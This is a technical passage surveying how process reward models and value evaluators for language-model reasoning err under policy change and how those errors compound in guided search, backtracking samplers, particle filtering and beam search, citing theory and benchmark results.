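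Theorists call the largest coverage ratio a *concentrability coefficient*. Jia and colleagues trace it to Munos's work from 2003 and later papers, including Chen and Jiang's. They distinguish two versions. The step-level version, $C_{\text{step}}$, is the largest ratio over all pairs of a state and the next action, and the whole-solution version is the largest ratio over all complete solutions. The step-level version is never larger than the whole-solution version, because the probability of reaching a state and taking a given action is the sum of the probabilities of all solutions that do so, and a ratio of two sums cannot exceed the largest ratio of their corresponding terms.

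### Errors that double at each step

Small residuals on the recorded prefixes are harder to get when the policies differ. If the evaluator cannot represent its own average next score (a failure of Bellman completeness), even a tiny error can grow exponentially along the chain.

Suppose solutions have ten steps and every prefix has value 0.5 under both models. The evaluator's score is $0.5+\theta_t x$, where $x$ measures how formally the latest step is written. Training fits a separate $\theta_t$ at each position, and the correct $\theta_t$ is always zero. Steps by $\mu$ have $x=0.5$ and steps by $\pi$ have $x=1$.

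With a million solutions, the success rate at the last prefix is typically off by 0.0005. If it is too high by that amount, training sets $\theta_9=0.001$, because recorded prefixes have $x=0.5$. One step earlier, the target is the score after a step by $\pi$, which is 0.501. Since $x$ is again 0.5 for the recorded prefix, training sets $\theta_8=0.002$. The value of $\theta$ doubles at each earlier position, up to $\theta_1=0.256$, and the bare problem gets a score of 0.756. If $\pi$ had written the data, $x$ would be 1 throughout and the error would stay at 0.0005.

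Wang, Foster and Kakade prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) that no method avoids this problem in general. Even when the value of every policy is a weighted sum of known features and the data cover all the features well, any method may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon to estimate the value of a given policy. They call the underlying problem *geometric error amplification*. Earlier exponential lower bounds usually relied on an exponentially large number of states, but this one does not.

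*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) settles a conjecture by Chen and Jiang by proving that the amount of data needed can grow with the number of possible states, even if the coverage ratio is bounded and the evaluator can represent the true values. This limit does not depend on long chains, since the proof's example works with three steps.

Both results apply to a fixed data set. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) emphasises this when it discusses the first result and a related one by Zanette, in which the learner has good data but cannot interact with the environment. A developer who can run $\pi$ is better off, because rollouts from $\pi$ give unbiased estimates of its values without bootstrapping.

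### How far final results can go

Jia and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem about data that contain only final results. Their method fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each solution add up to its result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average success rate of $\pi$, and let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the average sum of fitted rewards over solutions by $\pi$. If the method chooses from a finite set $\mathcal R$ of reward functions that contains the true one, and has $n$ solutions from $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

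$$\bigl|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)\bigr|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{step}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

for every policy $\pi$, where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. Final results are therefore enough to evaluate a different policy, at the cost of a factor $H^{3/2}$ and the square root of step-level coverage. Some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. Jia and colleagues note that, in the worst case, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one takes at least about $C_{\text{step}}/\varepsilon^2$ solutions, even with a reward for every step.

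The theorem covers average success over whole solutions. It does not guarantee an accurate $V^\pi$ at each prefix, which is what a process reward model needs. The theorem is most useful when nobody can check $\pi$'s answers, since otherwise a developer could estimate $J(\pi)$ by sampling solutions and checking them.

Step-level coverage is enough, which is surprising because the fit controls only the sum of the rewards over each solution. A reward that is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another fits the data perfectly. If $\pi$ combined these steps differently, the errors might no longer cancel.

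The proof shows that this cannot happen often when paths merge. Suppose openings A and B both lead to the same state, and endings X and Y can both follow it. The data contain many solutions of the forms A–X, B–X and B–Y, but almost none of the form A–Y, which $\pi$ tends to produce. If the reward for A is 0.3 too high, the reward for X must be 0.3 too low for A–X to fit the data. The reward for B must then be 0.3 too high and the reward for Y 0.3 too low, so the errors also cancel for A–Y. The general proof extends this argument to long chains and shows that states where it fails are rare under $\mu$, and hence also under $\pi$, up to the factor $C_{\text{step}}$.

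### Text prefixes do not merge

Because text prefixes form a tree, the reward for X after A is separate from the reward for X after B, and only A–Y solutions provide information about A–Y. The last prefix plus the last step is the complete solution, so the step-level and whole-solution coefficients are equal at that step. The theorem still holds, but step-level coverage no longer has an advantage.

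In the example with two wordings, the whole-solution coefficient for 50 steps is 640 million. If the state left out the wording of earlier steps, only the current step's wording would count, and $C_{\text{step}}$ would be 1.5. Ignoring the bound's constant and logarithm, reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 19 million solutions with these merged states and 8 quadrillion with full prefixes. These numbers are only a guide to the bound, and a network that generalises well across wordings could need far fewer solutions in either case.

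Jia and colleagues acknowledge this limit in a section on direct preference optimization, a method that trains language models on pairs of better and worse responses. They write that for models that append tokens to their context, step-level coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability". They give robotics as a setting where different trajectories can reach the same state and the paper's bounds improve on older ones. The guarantee for TBRM, whose proof builds on Jia and colleagues' proof, also contains a coverage factor, so it has the same limit when the data come from another policy.

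*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) compares models given all their previous actions with models given only a compact current state, such as the board in a puzzle. The bound for the first kind contains a coverage ratio over whole action histories, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$. The bound for the second kind uses a ratio over current states instead, but adds $2H^3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the system updates the state wrongly. With 50 steps, an error rate of one in a million adds 0.25.

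The first test of the idea used a ten-state combination lock and a bootstrapped method that learns the value of the best action. A small network given the current state learned the lock within 30,000 training steps, while one given the list of previous actions had not reached the end after 800,000.

They then trained language models on puzzles with GRPO. The table gives the average percentage of puzzles that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved:

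| What the model sees | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous actions | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Previous actions and boards | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Showing the board explains much of the gain, but models that saw only the current board, and so had less information, did better still. Another test used exact advantages instead of estimated ones and skipped the initial training on examples. The gap between the first and last rows narrowed to 10 points on Futoshiki (54.8% against 64.8%). This suggests that much of the original difficulty lay in exploring or in working out which moves had helped, though skipping the initial training may also have helped narrow the gap.

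Compact states have a larger advantage in this comparison than they would if the models reasoned normally. Yuan and Xie had the models output moves without reasoning, because a model that reasons tends to reconstruct the board in its own text. GRPO also does not train an evaluator, so only the combination lock directly tests value learning.

For mathematics, they suggest a state made up of the results established so far. An evaluator using this state could pool many derivations, but it would overrate any derivation whose mistake the state did not record, as in the earlier sign error example.

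### How large the errors are in practice

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of three published evaluators on solutions by six language models. For each problem, a language model wrote eight solutions and then completed every prefix of each solution eight times. They compared the evaluator's score for each prefix with the share of its completions that were correct.

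The table gives the mean squared difference for the main evaluator, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after the correction described below. The success rates are for one solution per problem.

| Language model | MATH-500 success | Before | After | AIME success | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
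| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 67.3% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

Most of the original error came from scores that were too high. For the smallest Llama model on MATH-500, overestimates accounted for 0.223 of the 0.241 error. The limited number of completions contributes at most 0.031 to any figure in the table, so sampling noise cannot explain the large errors.

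Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker language models and harder problems. The results support the link with harder problems for five of the six models. The link with weaker models fits MATH-500, where the two weakest models had the largest errors, but on AIME the smallest Llama model had the smallest error and the most successful model had the largest. One possible reason is that the evaluator gave low scores to many of the smallest model's flawed prefixes, while the stronger models wrote convincing prefixes that they could not finish correctly.

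A change of policy is only one possible cause of the overestimates. Park and colleagues point out that an evaluator that receives only the text has no information about which model will finish it. But the Qwen evaluator learned from labels that Zhang and colleagues had filtered by comparing rollouts with a judge's assessment of each step, so its scores are probably closer to a step's validity than to its value. That alone would make them overestimate value on hard problems. Another of the three evaluators, *Math-Shepherd*, may have learned from hard labels, which are too high even for the policy that generated them.

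The six language models also wrote different prefixes, so comparing them mixes the effects of new prefixes and changed values. Having all six models finish the same prefixes would isolate the effect of changed values.

### Retraining on the new model's completions

The correction starts with 500 training problems and uses the same procedure, sampling eight solutions per problem and eight completions per prefix. If solutions have 20 steps, this takes 640,000 completions. The team then retrains a small part of the evaluator to predict the success rates. Because the same policy wrote the prefixes and completed them, the correction accounts for both the new prefixes and the changed values.

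The evaluator predicts three quantiles of the success rate instead of one average. For a quantile $\beta$, the loss for a prediction $r$ and a measured rate $p$ is

$$\beta\max(0,p-r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,r-p).$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size. The best prediction is therefore low enough that the measured rate exceeds it about 90% of the time. The errors in the table use the median prediction, $\beta=0.5$.

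The correction reduced the squared error in all twelve cases, by 40% on average on MATH-500 and 83% on AIME. The AIME result is impressive because the training problems were much easier than AIME's. But the smallest Llama model almost never succeeded, so an evaluator that always returned 0 would probably also have had a tiny error for that model.

Simpler corrections use a single curve to map each old score to a new one. Park and colleagues tried three such corrections, which often worked poorly on AIME. A score of 0.8 may correspond to a high chance of success on an easy problem and a low one on a competition problem, but a single curve gives both the same corrected score.

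Accurate levels are useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each has a chance $p$ of being correct, the number needed for a probability $c$ of at least one correct solution is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $c=0.99$, this is 7 solutions at $p=0.5$ and 90 at $p=0.05$. With the original scores and a limit of 64, the method drew only about one solution per MATH-500 problem and gained nothing from selection. With corrected scores, Llama 3.1 8B solved 62.2% of the problems using 36% of the samples, compared with 64.4% using all of them.

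### Correct levels with the wrong ranking

In the chain where one mistake is fatal, a change of policy requires correcting only the level of the values. With $k$ steps left, an error-free prefix has value $0.9^k$ for one model and $0.95^k$ for the other. Raising the first value to the power 0.487 gives the second at every position, and prefixes with an error stay at zero, so the order of the prefixes doesn't change.

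Real models can differ in ways that no such curve corrects. Suppose a strong model finishes an algebraic approach correctly 90% of the time and a geometric one 80% of the time, while a weak model does so 30% and 50% of the time. An evaluator trained on the strong model overestimates the weak model's success rate by 0.45 on average. Subtracting 0.45 from its scores corrects the average but still ranks the algebraic approach first, even though the weak model does better with the geometric one. Any curve that preserves the order of scores has the same problem.

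Park and colleagues argue that ranking does not need calibration, because any increasing function of the true chance of success gives the same order. This is correct, but it helps only if the evaluator's scores are such a function for the model in use. Their retrained evaluator rereads the prefix, so it could in principle correct the order too, but they used the original scores to choose among solutions.

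Their results show that an evaluator's calibration can be a poor guide to how well it ranks solutions. ReasonEval-7B, the third evaluator, was fairly well calibrated before any correction. But using it to choose among 64 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave only 62.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 75.6% for a single random solution. The Qwen evaluator was poorly calibrated at first but reached 86.4%.

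### Later corrections

When a model predicts several quantiles separately, a higher quantile can come out below a lower one. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) prevents this by learning a single non-decreasing function for all quantiles. The method uses optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. On AIME, it reduced squared error by 66% on average, compared with 47% for their version of quantile regression. On MATH-500, the reductions were 44% and 25%, but those figures include problems from the training set.

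The comparison doesn't establish that the new method is better than Park and colleagues' original one. Ma and colleagues tested a version of quantile regression that trained only one layer on top of fixed features, while the original also adjusted weights inside the evaluator. The original reduced error on AIME by an average of 83%, more than either method in Ma and colleagues' comparison, although the uncorrected errors in the two papers also differ. Ma and colleagues still used the evaluator's original scores to choose among solutions, and they acknowledge that their correction depends on how well the base evaluator ranks.

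Qiao and colleagues' correction does not need completions from the new model. They train several scoring heads on one network, give more weight to those that predict best for similar prefixes, and then shift the weights towards the lower scores. If $\alpha_m$ is the weight of head $m$ and $r_m$ its score, the new weight is proportional to

$$\alpha_m\exp(-r_m/\beta),$$

where $\beta$ controls the strength of the shift. Averaged over four benchmarks of problems with images, the squared error fell from 0.209 for a standard evaluator to 0.173. Accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions rose from 55.0% to 56.5%, so the ranking improved slightly too.

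The shift towards lower scores can correct for a weaker policy only by accident. The final score always lies between the lowest and highest head scores, so if all the heads have learned $V^\mu$ exactly, the shift changes nothing, however weak $\pi$ is. If $\pi$ is stronger than $\mu$, the shift goes in the wrong direction. The method lowers scores more where the heads disagree, which mainly addresses unfamiliar prefixes.

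A more direct approach is to tell the evaluator which policy it is scoring. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *$V_0$*, give their evaluator a list of problems that a model has attempted, with the results, and have it predict the model's chance of solving a new problem. The evaluator can then track a changing model without further training, as long as the list is up to date. Because the evaluator could learn only how strong each model is in general and ignore the new problem, the team added a loss that compares solved and unsolved problems for the same model.

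In tests on three language models during reinforcement learning, the evaluator's squared error was 0.072, 0.098 and 0.099, compared with 0.113, 0.098 and 0.140 for an ordinary value network. Its advantage in ranking problems was largest early in training, before the ordinary network had adapted to the policy. However, it scores only the bare problem. To score partial solutions, the evaluator would have to predict, from a model's record on whole problems, how well that model can continue from a particular step that it or another model has written.

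## How scoring errors build up when the evaluator steers generation

An evaluator that ranks finished solutions chooses once per problem, while one that guides a solution as it is written chooses at every step, and each choice determines which prefixes it scores next. For example, *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to look up information, guides generation with a small evaluator model trained on final results.

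### One choice or many

If every score is within $e$ of the true value and a search picks the highest-scored candidate, that candidate's true value is at most $2e$ below the best candidate's. The loss reaches $2e$ when the chosen candidate's score is $e$ too high and the best candidate's is $e$ too low. Finished solutions are either right or wrong, so when $e$ is below 0.5, every correct solution outscores every incorrect one and the loss is zero. The loss can reach the full $2e$ when the candidates are partial solutions that the model will finish without further guidance from the evaluator.

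With exact scores, choosing the best of several steps sampled from the policy cannot lower the chance of success on average. The best sample is at least as good as the average one, and by the Bellman equation the average value after the next step equals the current value. With scoring errors of up to $e$, each choice can lower the expected chance of success by up to $2e$. After $H$ choices, the solution's chance of success can be as much as $2He$ below that of unguided generation. For $e=0.01$ and $H=50$, this bound is 1, which doesn't rule out any loss because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

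Errors this small can ruin a search. Suppose the value starts at 0.5, each of 50 steps raises or lowers it by 0.01 with equal probability, and the model then writes its answer. If both kinds of step are always among the candidates, a search guided by an exact evaluator always picks a step that raises the value, and ends at 1. A single wrong choice lowers the final value by only 0.02, but an evaluator with errors slightly above 0.01 can rank every bad step above every good one, and the search then ends at 0. Without guidance, the model would succeed half the time.

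The classical version of this bound is due to Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, who slightly tightened a result from a 1987 textbook by Bertsekas. It concerns endless tasks with a discount factor $\gamma$, and scores within $e$ of the *optimal* values, which assume that every later action is the best one. Always taking the action that looks best then loses at most

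$$\frac{2\gamma e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The proof starts from the state with the largest loss, $L$. The chosen action scored at least as high as the best one, so choosing it loses at most $2\gamma e$, and the loss from the next state onwards is at most $\gamma L$. Solving $L\le 2\gamma e+\gamma L$ gives the bound $L\le 2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.98$, which corresponds to about 50 steps, the bound is $98e$. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds exist for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

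A process reward model usually estimates a prefix's value under the policy that will complete it, rather than under an optimal policy, so greedy selection can go wrong even when the scores are exact. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here with 20 binary digits that the policy writes at random. A string that starts with 1 earns 1/512. A string that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. An opening 1 therefore has value 1/512 and an opening 0 has value 1/1,024, so a greedy search chooses 1 and earns 1/512. If it had started with 0, the same evaluator could have guided it to a reward of 1. Beam search, which keeps several of the best prefixes at each step, also drops every string starting with 0 unless it keeps more than 512 prefixes.

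### A bound from residuals

For evaluators trained on one-step targets, bounding the Bellman residuals is a more natural assumption than bounding the value errors. Residuals of size $e$ can add up to a value error of $He$, and replacing $e$ with $He$ in the bound $2He$ gives $2H^2e$. Singh and Yee make the same substitution in the discounted case, which gives a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and refer to Williams and Baird for tighter bounds.

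The extra factor of $H$ comes from combining two worst cases that cannot both occur in full. A direct argument avoids it. The average score after the policy's next step is $f(s_t)-b(s_t)$, where $b$ is the residual. On average the highest-scored candidate scores at least this much, so the search's score falls by at most $b(s_t)$ per step. At the end, the score equals the result. The search's average result is therefore at least $f(s_0)$ minus the residuals on its path. The starting score is in turn the true value plus the residuals that the policy meets when it writes alone, so

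$$V(s_0)-\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}(R)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}\sum_t b(s_t)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t b(s_t).$$

If every residual is at most $e$ in absolute value, the right-hand side is at most $2He$. With $H = 50$ steps and $e = 0.001$, the loss is at most 0.1, whereas the chained bound gives 5.

The inequality requires small residuals both on the prefixes the search visits and on those the policy generates on its own, but training data usually cover only the latter. Van Roy's *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* studies evaluators that sort states into groups and give every state in a group the same score. Its loss bounds improve when training weights states by how often the resulting policy visits them.

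A residual that is the same everywhere cancels out of the inequality. The earlier evaluator whose score drifted slowly downwards had a large starting error, but it gave all candidates at the same step the same score, so it would neither help nor harm a search. Residuals harm a search when they are larger along its path than along ordinary solutions, which happens when the search picks prefixes that look promising but turn out worse than expected.

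### Small biases in step-by-step sampling

A search can also choose steps at random in a way that favours high scores. The target is then the policy's own distribution over correct solutions, so that each correct solution keeps its relative frequency and incorrect ones disappear. If the values are exact, choosing each next step with probability proportional to

$$\pi(a\mid s)\,V(s+a)$$

reaches this target exactly, with only $H$ choices. Rohatgi and colleagues show what happens when estimated scores replace $V$.

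In their first example, the policy writes the letters $a$, $b$ and $c$ with equal probability, and a solution is correct if it contains no $c$. A prefix without a $c$ has value $(2/3)^{H-t}$. The evaluator is exact except that it multiplies the score by $1+e$ whenever the latest letter is $a$. Correct solutions should contain $a$ and $b$ equally often, but the sampler writes $a$ with probability $(1+e)/(2+e)$, which is 0.524 for $e=0.1$.

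The usual measure of the damage is total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

| Letters, with e = 0.1 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The number of extra a's grows in proportion to $H$, while the natural variation in the number of a's grows only in proportion to $\sqrt H$. The distance is therefore of order $e\sqrt H$ until it approaches 1. Any prefix with a c gets a score of zero, so every solution is still correct, and the error in this example affects only which correct solutions appear.

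In the second example, the evaluator's scores lag by one digit, so each prefix gets the exact value of the prefix one digit shorter. The policy writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, whereas under the target 1s should make up 73% of the digits. No score is wrong by more than a factor of two, but both candidates for the next digit always get the same score. The sampler therefore writes 1 half the time, as it would with no evaluator. An evaluator of mathematical reasoning would behave similarly if it detected an error only when the next step used the wrong result.

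### Why consistent scores do not compound

The probability that step-by-step sampling writes a particular solution $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\frac{f(s_H)}{f(s_0)}\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{f(s_t)}{\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\bigr)}.$$

Each factor in the product compares a score with the average next score, so it is a Bellman residual written as a ratio. In the three-letter example with $e=0.1$, the factor is 1.048 after an a and 0.952 after a b. These small distortions multiply along the solution.

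If the scores satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, every factor is 1 and the intermediate scores drop out. The scores are then the exact values for the reward $f(s_H)$, which may not be the right reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that in this case the distance from the target is at most $\sqrt{2\log\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any score is wrong. Their bound for scores that violate the equation is $H$ times as large. For $\kappa=1.01$, the first bound is 0.14 at any length, and the second exceeds 1 for chains of eight or more steps.

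This is an argument for one-step training, which directly pushes neighbouring scores towards agreement, while outcome regression does so only indirectly. An evaluator with a larger value error can even steer generation better than one with a smaller error. The drifting evaluator had a much larger value error than the one whose scores were randomly 0.1 too high or too low, but drift leaves the policy's choices unchanged. With the other evaluator, the policy would choose a step scored 0.4 twice as often as an equally good one scored 0.2.

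However, training reduces residuals but does not eliminate them, and a factor of 1.01 at each step still compounds to 2.7 over 100 steps. Consistent scores can also be uninformative. The evaluator that always returned 0.5 was consistent at almost every step but would give a search no guidance.

Scores can also be consistent by construction. If $\tilde\pi$ is a second language model, the product of the ratios $\tilde\pi(a\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)$ along a prefix always satisfies the Bellman equation. TBRM's log-ratios have this form. Rohatgi and colleagues use their result to explain why such implicit scores guided generation better than directly trained ones in earlier experiments. They add that implicit scores may be harder to learn.

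### A sampler that can go back

The late evaluator in the second example does contain useful information, since it reveals one step later whether the last choice was good. To use it, the sampler must be able to undo that choice. The method that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, VGB, moves up and down the tree of prefixes. From a prefix $s$ it

- adds step $a$ with weight $\pi(a\mid s)\,f(s+a)$;
- deletes the latest step with weight $f(s)$.

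The walk chooses among these moves in proportion to their weights, except that half the time it stays put to ensure convergence. In the three-letter example with $e=0.1$, the chance of deleting the latest letter is 51.2% if it is an a, which is overrated, and 48.8% if it is a b.

These small corrections produce exactly the right distribution over complete solutions. If we multiply both weights by $\pi(s)$, the probability that the policy writes the whole prefix, each link in the tree has the same weight in both directions, $\pi(s+a)f(s+a)$. In the long run, the walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete solution has only one link, with weight $\pi(y)f(y)$. If the method checks final answers, $f(y)=R$, and the walk visits complete solutions in exactly the target proportions. Errors in the intermediate scores affect only how long the walk takes to reach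 those proportions.

With exact scores, the walk moves forwards and backwards equally often, so it takes about $H^2$ moves to travel a distance of $H$. The theorem shows that if every intermediate score is within a factor $1+e$ of the truth, about $H^2(1+e)^4$ moves are enough, up to logarithmic factors. After that many moves, the walk is at a complete solution with probability at least $1/(8(1+e)H)$, so reaching one takes about $H$ restarts. Modifying the walk to stay longer at complete solutions reduces the total computation from order $H^3$ to order $H^2$.

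This is worthwhile when the policy rarely succeeds by itself. In the three-letter example with 100 letters, a correct solution appears once in $4\times10^{17}$ unguided attempts, while $H^2$ is only 10,000. But if the policy solves a 100-step problem half the time, writing fresh solutions until one is correct takes 200 steps on average.

The walk adapts a method that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. In 2010, Hayes and Sinclair asked whether any method could work with substantially fewer than $H^2$ scores. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026), in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*, prove that if the scores may be wrong by a constant factor, no method can in general improve on $H^2$ by more than logarithmic factors. If the scores are exact, about $H$ are enough. The $H^2$ limit does not apply when the target distribution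 belongs to a known class whose size is less than exponential in $H^2$. Golowich and colleagues use such a class to model test-time training, in which the language model's weights change during the search.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that the sampler belongs to a broader family of processes that can return to earlier prefixes, and *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts the sampler to models that fill in masked tokens instead of generating text from left to right.

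### When a small average error is not enough

The theorem requires every score to be roughly right, but regression controls only an average of the errors. Rohatgi and colleagues examine which average-error bounds would be enough, and the ones that training naturally provides are too weak.

Suppose exactly one string of 40 binary digits is correct, and the policy writes digits at random. The evaluator returns 0 for the first 20 digits and exact values afterwards. Its largest error is about one in a million, far smaller than any trained evaluator could achieve, but a search gets no information from it until it happens to find the correct first 20 digits among about a million possibilities. The 100-step chain had the same weakness, where an evaluator that always returned 0 had a very low squared error.

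Measuring errors as ratios does not help if they are averaged over the prefixes the policy usually writes, because correct solutions may pass through prefixes it almost never writes, where large errors hardly change the average. If the search cannot check final answers, a small mean squared error in the log of the score is also not enough, even when the average covers correct solutions.

A condition that does work limits the averages of $f/V$ and $V/f$ over correct solutions, so it penalises scores that are far too high or far too low. VGB then has a weaker guarantee that, after on the order of $H^5$ moves, most correct solutions have a probability not too far below the target. For $H=100$ and nearly exact scores, 90% of the target's probability lies on solutions that the sampler writes at least 1/48,000 as often as it should. This fraction is far from exponentially small, but the bound is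 too loose to set practical budgets.

A simple precaution, based on one of the proofs, is to add a constant to every score. If no score is off by more than $e$ times the policy's success rate on the whole problem, adding that amount satisfies the condition. This keeps a search from permanently abandoning a prefix whose score is wrongly close to zero. Choosing the constant requires a rough estimate of the success rate, which is hard to get for problems the policy rarely solves.

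### Backtracking with trained evaluators

For the three-letter task, Rohatgi and colleagues trained small networks on up to 10,000 solutions of 5 to 10 letters. VGB stayed closer to the target than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with length. The number of moves VGB made grew roughly quadratically with length for well-trained evaluators but seemed to grow considerably faster for those trained on little data.

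Another task produced late scores in a trained evaluator. In strings of 32 to 50 binary digits, every fourth or fifth digit was a check digit that depended on whether the sum of the digits just before it was odd or even. A string was correct if all its check digits were 0. Networks are slow to learn whether such sums are odd or even, but they easily learn to recognise a wrong check digit once it appears. If the evaluator can recognise wrong check digits only after they appear, step-by-step sampling has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing a correct string with ten check digits. After the earliest stages of training, VGB found correct strings faster than step-by-step sampling, and its advantage grew with string length.

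With language models the benefits were more modest. On a task of completing bracket sequences, neither of two block-by-block methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety at any setting, when all used about the same number of queries to the model. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB reproduced the correct distribution of lengths better than step-by-step sampling, with an error of 70 against 92, but the two were about equal on the types of object in the tests and the number of distinct tests.

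These experiments mostly measure how closely outputs match a target distribution. The outputs are short compared with a long chain of thought, and the tasks did not include competition mathematics. VGB usually needed more computation. Its implementation also stopped at the first complete solution, which saves time but can bias the results in a way the theorem does not cover.

### Keeping many partial solutions

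Backtracking is sequential, so it cannot easily use parallel hardware. *Particle filtering* keeps $N$ partial solutions, extends each by one step, and gives each a weight equal to its new score divided by its old one. It then draws the next $N$ partial solutions in proportion to these weights, so promising ones multiply and others disappear. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, bound its distance from the target by

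$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(1+D)}{N}},$$

where $C$ is the largest factor by which one step can raise the value and $D$ measures the error of the scores, averaged over correct solutions. The method takes only about $H$ rounds, but the bound asks for very many partial solutions. With $H=100$, $C=2$ and exact scores, a distance of 0.1 requires two million of them.

Even with exact scores, ordinary particle filtering needs on the order of $\sqrt H$ partial solutions, because they compete with each other for places. A variant that accepts or rejects each extension separately needs only one when the scores are exact. But when scores are wrong by a constant factor, every filtering method that ignores later scores when choosing what to keep needs nearly $\log H$ partial solutions, so any fixed number eventually becomes too small as chains grow.

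Golowich, Chen and colleagues found that on most MATH-500 problems, particle filtering with 32 partial solutions, followed by choosing the highest-scored solution, was at least as accurate as best-of-32. They also made the evaluator's probabilities sharper or flatter on ten problems and measured the resulting error $D$. Larger errors often went with higher accuracy. They suggest that sharper scores remove wrong prefixes more effectively but also lose some correct approaches. That loss counts as an error when the target is a distribution, but it does not matter to a user who needs one right answer. Larger score errors did predict larger sampling errors on a controlled text-generation task, where they could measure distance from the target.

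### Searching for overrated prefixes

Held-out data measure an evaluator's error on typical prefixes, but a search continues from prefixes with unusually high scores. Suppose the true values of eight candidate steps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest-scored candidate is then 0.03 better than a typical one, but its score is 0.13 too high.

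In this case selection still helps, and more candidates help more. With 64, the average gain rises to 0.05. The outcome is different if a few errors are very large. Suppose one candidate in 100 contains a fatal but convincing mistake that earns it a score of 0.95, and all the others have accurate scores below that. The evaluator's mean squared error on held-out data is only 0.009. But a greedy search takes such a candidate whenever one appears, and then it cannot succeed:

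| Candidates per step | Search ruined after 1 step | Search ruined after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | 8% | 55% |
| 64 | 47% | 99.8% |

With 64 candidates, the mean squared error on the chosen prefix is 0.43 at the first step, almost 50 times the held-out error. Larger search budgets and longer chains cause similar harm because both give the search more chances to find a mistake that the reward model scores highly. Backtracking would help only if the scores fell once the mistake affected later steps.

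### When search loses to plain resampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling on grade-school and competition problems. Beam search generated eight candidates for every prefix it kept. Yu, Li and Wang matched the methods by the number of finished solutions, so beam search used more computation. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

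The table shows the coverage of search minus the coverage of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark. The evaluator was trained by outcome regression. For the last row, both the evaluator and the generator were trained only on problems from levels 1 to 4.

| Difficulty | 1 finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 |
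| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 |

At every level, search was better when it produced one solution and worse when it produced 32. An evaluator trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels showed the same reversal, with deficits of up to 46 points. TDRM's searches showed steady gains, but those tests stopped at 16 candidates and measured final-answer accuracy, so they do not contradict this result.

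Coverage is a demanding measure for beam search because its 32 solutions, unlike independent ones, may all descend from a few early prefixes and inherit the same mistake. To find out how often the evaluator was responsible for failed searches, Yu, Li and Wang completed each candidate 4 or 16 times and counted it as valid if any attempt succeeded. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, valid candidates were available at some step but the search kept none of them. When they increased the number of candidates at the first step, up to 256, more problems had a valid candidate, but the evaluator's success at keeping one improved little, levelled off or declined. A possible explanation is that larger pools contain more convincing mistakes.

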